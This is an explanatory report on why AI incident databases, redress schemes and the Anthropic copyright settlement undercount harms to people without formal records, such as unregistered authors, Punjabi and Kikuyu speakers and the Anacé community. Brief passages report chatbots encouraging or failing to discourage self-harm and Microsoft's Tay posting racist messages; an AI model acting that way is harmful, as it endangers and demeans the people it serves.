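# Why AI harms to people without formal records are undercounted

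## Who lacks formal records, and what does it mean for harm to them to be undercounted?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or allegedly caused, harm or a near miss. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners have several ways of learning about incidents and answering for them, and nearly all depend on documents. Somebody files a form, quotes a registration number, ticks a box for ethnicity or language, or signs for an organisation that the authorities recognise. Some harm goes unrecorded by all of these systems, but it is harder to establish whether more goes unrecorded when the people harmed lack the documents.

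A formal record is a document or database entry that an institution accepts as proof of who someone is, what they own or what happened to them. Examples include land titles and copyright registrations. Institutions usually do not accept a neighbour's word as proof, even when it is accurate.

AI incident databases, redress, algorithmic audits and impact assessments all depend on such records. Editors compile incident databases largely from news reports and public submissions. Redress is any route by which a harmed person can have a decision reversed or receive compensation, such as an appeal to a platform, a lawsuit or a settlement fund. An algorithmic audit is a structured check of a system's behaviour. It often compares results across groups, so the auditor has to know who belongs to which group. A person can be left out of an audit, even if she has never had a complaint, because the dataset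 has no column for her group. An impact assessment, usually written before deployment, identifies who a system may affect and how.

### Three groups

J. Scott Coatsworth is an independent American novelist who pays for his own editing and covers. For years he had registered only one of his books, *Skythane*, with the US Copyright Office. Registration costs about $45 before publication and $65 after, and Coatsworth writes in *The Copyright Jungle* that some books never earn $45. US copyright exists without registration, so he lost little by skipping it. Then the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over pirated books it had downloaded. The notice to authors, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice*, limited payment to books that had both a timely US registration and an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Coatsworth objects to this rule, though he does not claim that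 Anthropic took his books.

Every book the web designer Ethan Marcotte had written was in LibGen, one of the pirate libraries in the case, but the settlement's search page listed only some old ones he had co-authored. In *A right to copy*, Marcotte (2025) guessed that his former publisher had never registered the others. An informal creator here means anyone whose work lacks the record an institution requires, which can include an author with a publisher.

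Speakers of minority languages are a subtler case because they often have identity papers but lack any record of their language in the places where it would matter. In November 2020 a Facebook user shared a 17-minute interview from a Punjabi-language broadcaster and added a warning that the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation, was threatening India's Sikh minority. The Oversight Board, which Facebook's owner (now Meta) set up to review its moderation decisions, describes what happened next in *Punjabi concern over the RSS in India*. After another user reported the post, a human reviewer took it down and an automatic restriction locked the user who had shared it out for a fixed period. Facebook refused to hear an appeal, citing staff shortages in the pandemic. It restored the post only after the Board selected the case, and Facebook could not identify the words that had supposedly broken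 its rules.

Facebook had not translated those rules into Punjabi, which has 30 million speakers in India. It also did not publish error rates by language, so nobody outside the company could have known whether its reviewers made more mistakes in Punjabi than in English.

The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes how, in early 2025, Meta's detection tool deleted a comment because it contained "tugeges", a Kikuyu word on Meta's slur list for Swahili markets. Many Kenyans use the word to mock blind political loyalty. A moderator rejected the user's appeal. Meta restored the comment five months after the user wrote it, when the Board's questions had led the company to take the word off the list.

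A whole community can also lack records. The Anacé, an Indigenous people in the Brazilian state of Ceará, claim the land where developers are building a data centre for TikTok. Permit rules require the authorities to consult Indigenous communities before construction on their land. According to People of Color in Tech's *An Indigenous Group In Brazil Is Planning To Take TikTok To Court* (2025), the authorities did not speak to the Anacé because the community has no official ownership of the land. TikTok and its local partners say they comply with the rules (heise online, *TikTok*). In September 2026 federal prosecutors and public defenders sued to keep the centre from operating until the Anacé have been consulted and the developers have produced a full environmental impact study (Monteiro, 2026, *MPF e DPU pedem paralisação de mega data center do TikTok*).

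The Anacé fear harm to their water and heritage from a building rather than from an algorithm's output, so an impact assessment ought to cover it, but an incident database probably would not. Some settlements also lack legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and bring claims in the community's own name. Without it, the community cannot be named as the "applicant" on the form.

All of these people left some record. Coatsworth and Marcotte keep websites, the Facebook user reached a board that takes very few cases, and the Anacé found allies among prosecutors. Their cases are a poor guide to how often such harm occurs, because the people least likely to enter any record are also the least likely to become examples.

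### Capture probability

Capture probability is the chance that a given record includes a harm that occurred. It varies by group and by record, so the same person may have a fair chance of appearing in a platform's appeals log and almost none of appearing in a public database. If *H* people in a group are harmed and each has capture probability *p*, the record will include about *p* × *H* of them.

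Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 members each, and an AI system harms 100 people in each. If the capture probability is 10% for A and 1% for B, the record will hold about 10 cases from A and 1 from B. A reader who takes the record at face value will conclude that A suffers ten times as much harm, although the two groups suffer equally. This is a differential undercount, a gap in recorded harm between groups that comes from different capture probabilities rather than different amounts of harm. B may even be missing from the record entirely. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of B's 100 cases is recorded is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, compared with less than one in 30,000 for A.

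The record has missed 90 people in A and 99 in B. Measured by missing cases the groups look much alike, and a finding that "most harm goes unreported" would be true of both. But it would be just as true if capture were 5% for everyone, and then the comparison between the groups would come out right. Universal underreporting therefore does not prove that people without records fare worse. Nor does a lopsided record, since several different worlds can produce one:

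| Invented situation | People harmed (A, B) | Capture probability (A, B) | Expected records (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm, unequal capture | 100, 100 | 10%, 1% | 10, 1 |
| Equal harm, equal capture | 100, 100 | 5%, 5% | 5, 5 |
| Unequal harm, equal capture | 100, 10 | 10%, 10% | 10, 1 |
| B harmed more, captured less | 100, 300 | 10%, 1% | 10, 3 |

The first and third rows produce identical records, so telling them apart requires outside information about how much harm occurred or how people came to report it.

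Undercounting is often confused with a separate claim, that people without records also do worse once someone hears their case. Suppose a tribunal upholds half of all cases from either group. On average, A's ten cases produce five remedies and B's single case produces half of one. Remedies per harmed person differ tenfold, although the tribunal treated both groups alike. Success rates can also mislead in the other direction. If only B's strongest cases reach the tribunal, B may win more often than A while most of its injured members get nothing.

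Full counts of the people affected are rare. The Anthropic settlement comes unusually close to having one because the pirated collection can be searched by title. Jenny Nagle, who heads the New Zealand Society of Authors, said in RNZ's *NZ authors among global payout* (2025) that the data included about 3,500 New Zealand titles, but that probably only dozens of local authors were eligible for payment. These figures don't make a percentage, since one counts titles and the other counts authors, but the drop is steep, and Nagle attributed it to the requirement of US registration.

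### Why the missing are not a random sample

Four bodies of theory give reasons to expect that harms to some people go unrecorded more often than harms to others, though the theories don't all concern the same people. If so, the record is unrepresentative as well as incomplete.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott described how customary land rights overlap. One household may farm a field, others may graze it after the harvest, and someone else may have a claim on the trees. No tax office can administer thousands of such arrangements, so states drew up maps on which each plot had one owner and one number. They wanted land to be what Scott called legible, meaning described in a form that an institution can read and act on. Standard measures, permanent surnames and official languages served the same purpose. Because officials enforce what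 is on the map, rights left off it tend to lose their force.

By Scott's account, records will miss people whose property or identity rests on custom, and will miss them as whole communities. The Anacé, who fit this description closely, wrote in the Big Issue that Indigenous areas are "made invisible by the State itself". Existing records can also harm people. According to an essay from the Social Science Research Council, officials in India have used old satellite images to deny rehousing to people in informal settlements, and new algorithms let them automate and expand the practice. The officials give these images more weight than what residents know about their own homes. Scott also saw why people might want to stay out of official registers, which were used to tax and conscript them, so some people may be missing from records by choice.

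People have to recognize that they have been injured before they can report it. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognizing that an experience has been injurious. Blaming is attributing the injury to somebody's fault and believing that something could be done about it. Claiming is asking whoever seems responsible for a remedy. In the paper's example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when workers stopped taking this for granted.

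Felstiner and his co-authors argued that most injuries drop out early in the process of becoming disputes, and that social position helps decide which ones do. Better-off consumers report more dissatisfaction with their purchases, which the researchers attributed to higher expectations rather than worse goods. They also described a Chicago television programme about a woman who had won damages after a strip search during a traffic stop. The broadcast prompted hundreds of women to telephone the station about similar searches they had already undergone.

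Naming an injury is especially hard with AI, because the injury may leave nothing to notice. The Anthropic notice warned authors that their books might be in the company's datasets without their knowledge. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) points out that people in the Global South who try to claim redress from a technology company often reach a regional office with no responsibility for algorithmic harm. Modest disadvantages at each step compound. Someone with an 80% chance of getting through each of four steps has a 41% chance of completing them all, while someone with a 60% chance at each step has a 13% chance.

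Felstiner and colleagues concluded that cheaper courts and better appeals help people who have already recognised an injury and blamed someone for it, so improving the last step alone may widen the gap between them and everyone else. They also sketched a way to test who fails to recognise an injury. Suppose 30% of a population exposed to radiation will develop cancer and only 10% know that they are ill. If those who know have more schooling than the rest, schooling probably helps people to recognise the illness, provided that schooling is unrelated to who falls ill. Inferring a differential undercount from a gap in AI incident records requires a similar assumption.

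Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, wrote about people who know what they want from an institution and still do not get it. *Administrative Burden* (2018) distinguishes learning costs (finding out that a scheme exists and whether one qualifies), compliance costs (forms, fees, proofs) and psychological costs (stress, stigma, loss of autonomy). Coatsworth ran into the first two when he finally decided to register another book. He chose a faster option and discovered at the checkout that his $65 fee had become $1,415. A large publisher has staff to avoid such mistakes. Herd and Moynihan would expect the people missing from records to be those short of money, time, confidence or help, whether or not they belong to a recognisable community. They would also expect the gap to change with how much of the work institutions choose to do themselves. Their positive example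 is US Social Security, where the government keeps the earnings records and retirees have comparatively little to prove.

Testimonial injustice, as the philosopher Miranda Fricker defines it in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Fricker included cases in which prejudice keeps anyone from asking the speaker at all. Such prejudice would leave fewer records, because officials would dismiss complaints or never invite them, and it would lead to worse results in the cases they do hear. An honest mistake does not count, so the concept is hard to apply to the Punjabi post. Facebook blamed the video's length and complexity and the volume of work, and the user's appeal failed because nobody read it. Those facts are compatible with prejudice but do not establish it.

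The four accounts differ on what would happen if people had the missing document. On Scott's view, if the Anacé had a land title, the authorities would have to consult them. If Fricker's mechanism is at work, officials would consult the Anacé but still discount what they said. Herd and Moynihan would predict that waiving the copyright fee would help the novelist who had weighed it against his sales. The waiver would not help a novelist who never learned that a company had copied her book.

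## At which steps does a harm drop out of AI incident databases?

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sets out six filters that a harm must pass before a public database of AI incidents includes it. Somebody must be able to notice the harm (detection), and somebody must recognise an AI system's part in it (attribution). Somebody must make a record, and the record must survive (recording). The record must then reach a person who will report it (disclosure and reporting). Finally, the database must pick up the report (capture), and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident (scope). Harms can drop out at different points. A novelist who never learns that a company copied her book cannot report it, while another may learn of the copying and write to her publisher, who files the letter and tells nobody.

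Mengesha and colleagues reasoned from how the databases work and did not measure how many harms each filter removes. They think the harms most likely to enter a database are sudden, obviously due to AI, and suffered by vocal English speakers with resources. The least likely are slow, diffuse harms to marginalised or remote people in places where institutions keep few records. Evidence for the individual filters comes mostly from other studies and is uneven.

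### Detection and attribution

Many harms go unnoticed regardless of who suffers them. To test their method, Mengesha and colleagues examined how often chatbots encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users turned to them for support. They found two matching entries for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, one of the two databases they examined. Using figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, they estimated that about 2.4 million such conversations took place that year. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots and their users behave much like ChatGPT and its users. But the gap is very large, and it concerns people in a rich, English-speaking country. The conversations were private, and few led to events that a newspaper would report. The gap is therefore evidence that harms are undercounted in general, not that some groups' harms are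 undercounted more than others'.

Lacking a formal record can make a harm even harder to detect. Marcotte could search LibGen for his books because each had a title and a named author. Someone who posts songs or stories under a nickname may have nothing to search for. When the harm involves language, people may easily see what happened to them but not the wider pattern, as with the user whose Punjabi post Facebook removed.

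Attributing a harm to AI takes knowledge that the injured person rarely has. Someone whose post disappears can see that it was deleted, but not whether a person or software deleted it. The public knows that a person removed the Punjabi post and that software removed the Kenyan comment only because the Oversight Board looked into both cases.

Mengesha and colleagues give an invented example in which no such institution steps in. A lender outside the English-speaking world scores applicants with a model that marks people down for living in particular postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist reports the story, and the lender replaces the system before anyone has formally named the pattern. Each applicant knows about his own refusal but would need other people's results to see the effect of the postcode. An applicant who already expects refusals, because he has no credit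 file or no registered address, has even less reason to suspect the model.

### Recording and disclosure

Institutions create records when people deal with them, so people who have no dealings with them leave fewer records. Institutions can also make up for weak evidence, as a case in Westfield, New Jersey, shows. In 2023, students at a high school there circulated AI-generated nude images of their female classmates. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) traces what followed through the reports in the AI Incident Database. The police never recovered an image, which hampered their investigation. But a parent wrote to other parents, a group of them wrote up their meeting with the school, the local council acknowledged the matter, and British newspapers began to cover it. The database entry has 21 reports that editors tagged as responses, while most incidents have none.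 If neither the school nor the police had heard the parents, the same images might have left no record.

A harm can also drop out because the affected person no longer has evidence of it. After a platform deletes a post, the platform holds the best evidence of what the post contained and why it was removed, so a user who cannot get an appeal heard has little to show a reporter.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAC, another public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Victims and the general public formed the largest group of people who disclosed these incidents, while AI developers and the organisations using their systems disclosed few. This suggests that people other than professionals can get a harm into a repository. However, the group also included bystanders, such as platform users who came across a deepfake of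 someone else. Every case in the sample had also already become public, so the finding doesn't show how many victims tried to be heard and failed.

A harm can also be recorded without the harmed person describing it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) coded 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children. Every incident had reached the repositories through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none of the records contained a child's own account. Children are an extreme case because they depend on adults for nearly everything, but the Anacé and settlements without legal personality also need somebody with recognised standing to speak for them.

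### How the two main databases capture reports

The AI Incident Database, governed by the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to submit reports, mostly news articles. Human editors decide which reports describe an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor with much less human labour. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant items. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

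The OECD's larger total partly reflects double counting. Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, and the monitor also includes some stories about general trends. In the self-harm test, a search of the OECD monitor returned 85 matches for 2024 and 2025, but only four individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and trend stories. Double counting probably widens gaps between groups, since a harm covered for months may get several entries while a harm reported in one local paper gets one at most. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) adds that the monitor took each entry's headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic, so it would tend to use an international outlet's version over a local reporter's.

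Whether the AI Incident Database captures a harm depends on what a fairly small number of people read. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Most contributors pass on articles they come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search foreign sources. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. One said the search for more articles on an incident ended when new ones added nothing or time ran out. The researchers also noticed seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system police use to locate gunfire by its sound, and suggested that this cluster might reflect what a few editors read as much as how often the problem occurs.

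Language narrows the intake further. All the database's reports were in English until August 2022, when McGregor and Varela (2022) announced in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* that it would accept reports in 133 languages. They offered the website in only English and Spanish, partly because they did not trust machine translation for the languages it handled worst. The list of 133 included Punjabi but not Kikuyu, the language of the word that Meta deleted in Kenya. Using data from March 2025, Richards and colleagues still described the reports as coming almost exclusively from English-language media. Accepting reports in a language evidently does not bring them in if contributors do not read its newspapers, or if its newspapers do not cover AI.

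The best regional figures are for Africa. Iradukunda (2026) calculated that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. The figures appear in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, an August post on the AI Incident Database's blog. More than 1.5 billion people live in Africa, close to a fifth of the world's population. The low shares do not prove an undercount, because AI may harm fewer Africans if they use it less or governments apply it to them less. Settling that would take an estimate of harm per exposure.

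Both databases cover Africa over the same years, so the amount of harm there cannot explain why its share of incidents is three times as large in one as in the other. The difference must come from how the databases collect and define incidents. Iradukunda notes that the AI Incident Database scans African news and fact-checking services, which could account for its higher figure. Duplicate entries for heavily covered events elsewhere could also have lowered Africa's share in the OECD monitor. The comparison does not show how many African harms are missing from both databases.

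Most of the African incidents on record involve deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda attributes this to monitoring that is too weak to find harms inside institutions or harms spread thinly over many people. That is plausible, though scams may simply be common. Her figures are also for whole countries, so they don't separate people who have passports and access to the press from people who have neither.

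### Scope, and the labels inside the database

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The OECD definition also covers circumstances and series of events. Neither definition excludes victims who lack documents. In practice, though, the emphasis on discrete events works against harms that build up slowly and seldom have a date, such as a community losing control of its songs or a language fading from use.

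Jiao and colleagues' results show how unevenly the surviving cases can be spread across types of harm. Of their 1,331 incidents, 447 (about a third) involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children. None was coded as cultural dispossession or exclusion, and only two were coded as marginalising a group. The researchers warned against reading the ranking as a measure of real prevalence. Their method may also have hidden some cases, because each incident could have only one code for harm to an individual and one for harm to society. A child whom a system both sexualised and excluded would probably appear under sexualisation. They did not record the country of each incident, so the dataset cannot be used to check whether exclusion went missing more often in some places than in others.

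Disadvantaged people do appear in the databases. Richards and colleagues classified the victims in 962 incidents and found that 34% of the incidents harmed "vulnerable individuals", a category for people harmed because of a protected characteristic, poverty or age. Only the general public (39%) and users (35%) appeared more often, and an incident could fall into several categories. An incident in which a chatbot produced racist replies would count as harming vulnerable individuals even if none of the people it insulted had reported it. The figure therefore shows that journalists write about harm to vulnerable groups, but not that members of those groups can get their own cases recorded.

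Even a harm that passes all six filters can be hard to find afterwards. When Ledford studied how the databases represented workers, the AI Incident Database held 721 incidents, as of August 2024, but had no way to select those that harmed workers. He searched by keyword instead, found 126 incidents, and judged 57 of them to be about labour after reading the reports. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. The OECD monitor did have a "workers" label, which returned 600 US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. The label covered both people whose jobs AI had changed and people who built AI systems.

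Many of the OECD entries came from arts and entertainment, where strikes in Hollywood had drawn heavy coverage. So creators as a class are not obviously undercounted, and the entertainment industry may well be overrepresented. But the strikers had unions and famous colleagues, which a self-published novelist like Coatsworth lacks, and his trouble with a registration rule is less likely to make the news. Ledford also found that the AI Incident Database's category for a system's input data had no place for the people who produced it. Anyone looking for harms to unregistered creators, or to people without papers, would probably have to search by hand, as he did.

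### How the filters compound

Disadvantages multiply across the six filters, as they do on the path to a dispute. Suppose groups A and B each suffer 1,000 harms, and 70% of A's remaining cases get through each filter, compared with 50% of B's. After six filters, A has about 118 records (0.7⁶ × 1,000) and B has about 16 (0.5⁶ × 1,000). A's cases are only 1.4 times as likely as B's to pass any one filter, but A ends up with about 7.5 times as many records (1.4⁶).

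Fixing a single filter would leave B far behind A. If all of B's cases passed detection, B would have about 31 records, roughly a quarter of A's 118. If B had been at a disadvantage at only one filter, it would have had 84. A large gap in the final count can therefore come from either one severe barrier or several slight ones, which call for different remedies.

The calculation assumes that every harm in a group has the same chance of passing each filter. Suppose instead that half of B's harms fall on people with good English and press contacts, and these harms pass each filter 80% of the time, while the other half pass 20% of the time. The average at the first filter is still 50%, but B now has about 131 records, more than A, and practically all of them come from its better-connected half. A researcher comparing the two groups would see no undercount of B. People without formal records are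 usually a minority within some larger group, so a database might hold plenty of cases from a country or linguistic community and next to none from its unregistered members.

These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example shows that a large differential undercount can arise without a large barrier at any step, but it is not evidence that such an undercount exists.

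Responses to harms already in a database bear on the claim that some people do worse once their case is heard. Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that, when no law compels a reply, organisations receive fuller responses than individual users do. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, the company published a blog post promising to improve. When a later incident harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month. The evidence is slender, because only 48 of the 962 incidents had any report tagged as a response, and it doesn't directly cover people without formal records.

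### What mandatory reporting would add

Databases built on news coverage depend on someone choosing to talk. A law could instead require companies to report what they know, without the injured person having to find a journalist. The European Union has the broadest such rule. Article 73 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (broadly, the companies that develop them or market them under their own name) to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator. Mengesha and colleagues write that deployers, the organisations that use the systems, also have reporting duties. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which could cover some kinds of discrimination.

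The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and migration, but not copyright or content moderation. If the invented lender with the postcode problem had operated in the EU, its system could have fallen under the reporting duty. Coatsworth's copyright dispute would not have, nor would the deletion of the Punjabi post or the Kikuyu comment. A provider also has to learn of a harm before reporting it. If it relies on customer complaints, its reports will also leave out people who cannot complain in the right language.

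The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The duty came into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the EU amended the Act earlier that year, and according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which regulate high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it appears to apply already, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not.

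Another EU reporting duty, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It has applied since August 2025, and its reports go to the AI Office in the European Commission. Under the amendment, the Office also receives some serious incident reports about AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), seeks to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework, which might eventually let officials compare the two sets of records. But Mengesha and colleagues do not expect the current laws to add much to public incident data, noting that nothing obliges the authorities to combine or publish the reports.

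California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to only a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, and it covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones, so India, Kenya and Brazil had no such system.

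Affected people have a smaller part in these laws than companies do. Article 73 of the EU Act gives them no role. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act's rules complain to a market surveillance authority, but a person must first suspect that an AI system was involved and that its use was unlawful. California's law requires the state to provide a reporting channel for the public as well as developers. It accepts only the same narrow class of extreme incidents from both, so an author whose book a company has copied could not use it.

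Company reports would help capture harms to people without formal records, because a provider can count a wrongly refused applicant even if the applicant never files a complaint. But to show whether some groups are undercounted more than others, the reports would have to describe the people affected. Jiao and colleagues propose adding standard fields to incident reports about children, including the child's age band and whether the child had used the system or only appeared in its output. A field for the language a system was operating in would be just as easy to add, and would let a regulator compare incidents across languages without asking any injured person to register.

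## What can creators claim when their works were never registered?

Under US copyright law, a missing registration costs creators money, and the lawsuit against Anthropic makes it possible to estimate how much. In 2021 and 2022 the company downloaded about seven million files from LibGen and a similar site, Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. But he refused to apply the exception to the library of pirated copies that Anthropic had built and kept. Two months later the company agreed to settle.

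### The conditions for payment

Only copyright owners of books on the fixed Works List can share in the settlement money. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) sets three conditions for a book to qualify. Each gave the authors' lawyers something they needed to bring a class action.

| Condition | What it gave the lawyers |
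|---|---|
| An ISBN, or Amazon's equivalent, the ASIN | A way to match a pirated file to a copyright registration |
| US registration within five years of first publication | A certificate that courts presume to be valid |
| US registration before Anthropic's download, or within three months of first publication | Access to statutory damages |

Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, range from $200 a work for an innocent infringer to $150,000 for a wilful one, with an ordinary minimum of $750. Under the Copyright Act, a creator cannot claim them if the infringement began before registration, apart from the three-month grace period. Statutory damages probably explain much of what Anthropic was willing to pay. For the 482,460 books on the Works List, they would total about $362 million at the ordinary minimum and about $72 billion at the maximum, and unregistered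 books would add nothing to either figure.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) treats every download as having happened on 10 August 2022, though nobody outside Anthropic could have known then that the date would matter. A novel published in 2016 and registered in 2020 qualifies. A novel published in 2010 and registered in 2018 fails because it was registered more than five years after publication. A novel self-published in 2019 and registered in 2023 also fails because it was registered after the assumed download date.

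The lawyers for the class defended the conditions in a draft ruling that they wrote for the judge, *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). They argued that matching books to registrations by author and title alone would be difficult, costly and prone to error. They added that the definition excludes no independent, foreign or non-English author, because anyone can register. That is true of the rule as written, but it is little help to an author who would have had to register years before the lawsuit. The judge's final order left the argument out and relied on the usefulness of registrations as evidence.

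A better defence of the filter is that the case might not have settled without it. Courts allow class actions when the same evidence can answer the main questions for everybody. Even with a list of registered books, Alsup saw some risk that disputes over ownership would break up the class. With millions of unregistered books, the lawyers would have had to establish who owned each one and what its owner had lost.

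For owners on the list, registration removed most of the work of claiming. Anthropic accepted that every listed book met the conditions, so an owner only had to establish her own rights in it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) reports that the administrator used the Copyright Office, ISBN services, authors' societies and more than 170 publishers to find potential claimants, and sent notices to 594,945 of them. By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3% of the list. The typical rate in a class action is around 10%, according to the Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation. Herd and Moynihan would expect a high rate from a scheme that did so much of the paperwork itself, although the size of the payment must have helped too. The rate is a share of books rather than people, and one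 publisher could claim thousands of titles on a single form.

### From seven million files to 482,460 books

The Works List amounts to about 7% of the seven million files, but the registration rule excluded fewer books than that percentage suggests. Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, a post on a blog that warns authors about bad deals and scams, repeats the explanation from the settlement's website. About 40% of the files were duplicates. Others were empty or corrupted, entered the pirate libraries after the cutoff, or had registrations that came more than five years after publication. Millions more had no registration at all.

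Removing the duplicates leaves about 4.2 million files. The listed books are 11.5% of those, so about 3.7 million other files remain. The website gave no exact number for the unregistered works, but "millions" means at least two million. Unregistered works therefore made up roughly half to nine-tenths of the distinct files.

The 482,460 books on the Works List are a lower bound on the number Anthropic pirated. If it also pirated at least two million unregistered works, the true number is at least five times as large, minus any works whose copyright had expired. In that case, the Works List omits most of the harm. This case shows a differential undercount more clearly than the incident databases can, because Anthropic copied the registered and unregistered books in the same way from the same libraries.

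Some of the missing books belong to established companies rather than informal creators. European countries have no such registration system, and Writer Beware notes that many of the non-English works in the pirate libraries lacked a US registration for that reason. Eight Italian publishers, among them Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the class. They are established firms with contracts and lawyers, but they had no reason to deal with a US government office. New Zealand's authors were in much the same position. The filter excludes people who had no dealings with the US Copyright Office, including many self-published Americans and many foreign companies. The published figures do not show how many of the missing books belong to each group.

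Self-published authors who did register and were on the list had an advantage over those with publishers. An author who owns her book outright keeps the whole payment, while one whose publisher still holds the rights usually gets half.

### Approval and payment

Alsup retired at the end of 2025. His successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled every objection. She also cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who put the payment at $3,127 for each claimed book. Even after fees, that is slightly more than $1.5 billion divided by the number of listed books. The payment is higher because about 42,000 books went unclaimed and the money is divided among the owners who did claim.

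The first instalment of the Anthropic settlement reached authors in the week of 23 November, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026). It was $2,203.56 a book, about 70% of the total, for books whose owners agreed on how to divide the money. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its last deposit. The British publisher Bloomsbury announced on 7 December that it had received £7.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026).

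Even within the class, some owners found it harder to claim than others. Textbook contracts vary, so the claim form doesn't offer textbook authors a default even split with their publishers. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that Kim Pawlak, head of the Textbook & Academic Authors Association, asked the court to acknowledge that the process burdens authors more than publishers, who have greater resources.

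Language was also a barrier. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website has English and French versions but no Spanish one. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel told the court she could not understand the notice and nobody had supplied a translation. She heard about the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, the day after the opt-out deadline, and then a stroke delayed her paperwork until the end of March. Judge Martínez-Olguín let her opt out late, but refused the same request from a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer who had received several notices. Esquivel had a lawyer and an international reputation, and a less prominent Spanish-speaking author might never have reached the judge.

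### When a publisher failed to register

Many authors believed their books were registered, because their contracts required the publisher to register them. In Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the blog's author describes checking her nine novels. Seven were in LibGen, and six of those were on the Works List. Her publisher had never registered the seventh.

The Authors Guild asked its contacts how often publishers had failed to register their authors' copyrights. *Survey Results Detail Publishers' Failure to Register Authors' Copyrights* reports that more than 500 authors replied, listing over 1,400 books. For 54% of the books, the author confirmed that the contract required the publisher to register the copyright. The Guild received answers about compliance for 864 books, and for 804 of them (93%) the author said the publisher had not registered the copyright. The Guild warns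 that the 93% reflects who chose to answer, since authors with a grievance had more reason to reply. It did not establish how many of these books Anthropic had downloaded. The survey shows that the failure affected hundreds of books across many imprints, but it can't be used to estimate how common the failure is.

Authors whose publishers failed to register their books as agreed may have a claim for breach of contract, but its value depends partly on the book's age. Publishing contracts often fall under New York law, which generally allows six years from the breach. An author whose publisher should have registered her book in 2015 would have run out of time in 2021, before anyone knew that Anthropic had copied it. Of the 804 books in the survey, 483 came out before 2019. Not all of the 321 published between 2019 and 2025 are good candidates either, because some appeared after Anthropic had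 finished downloading.

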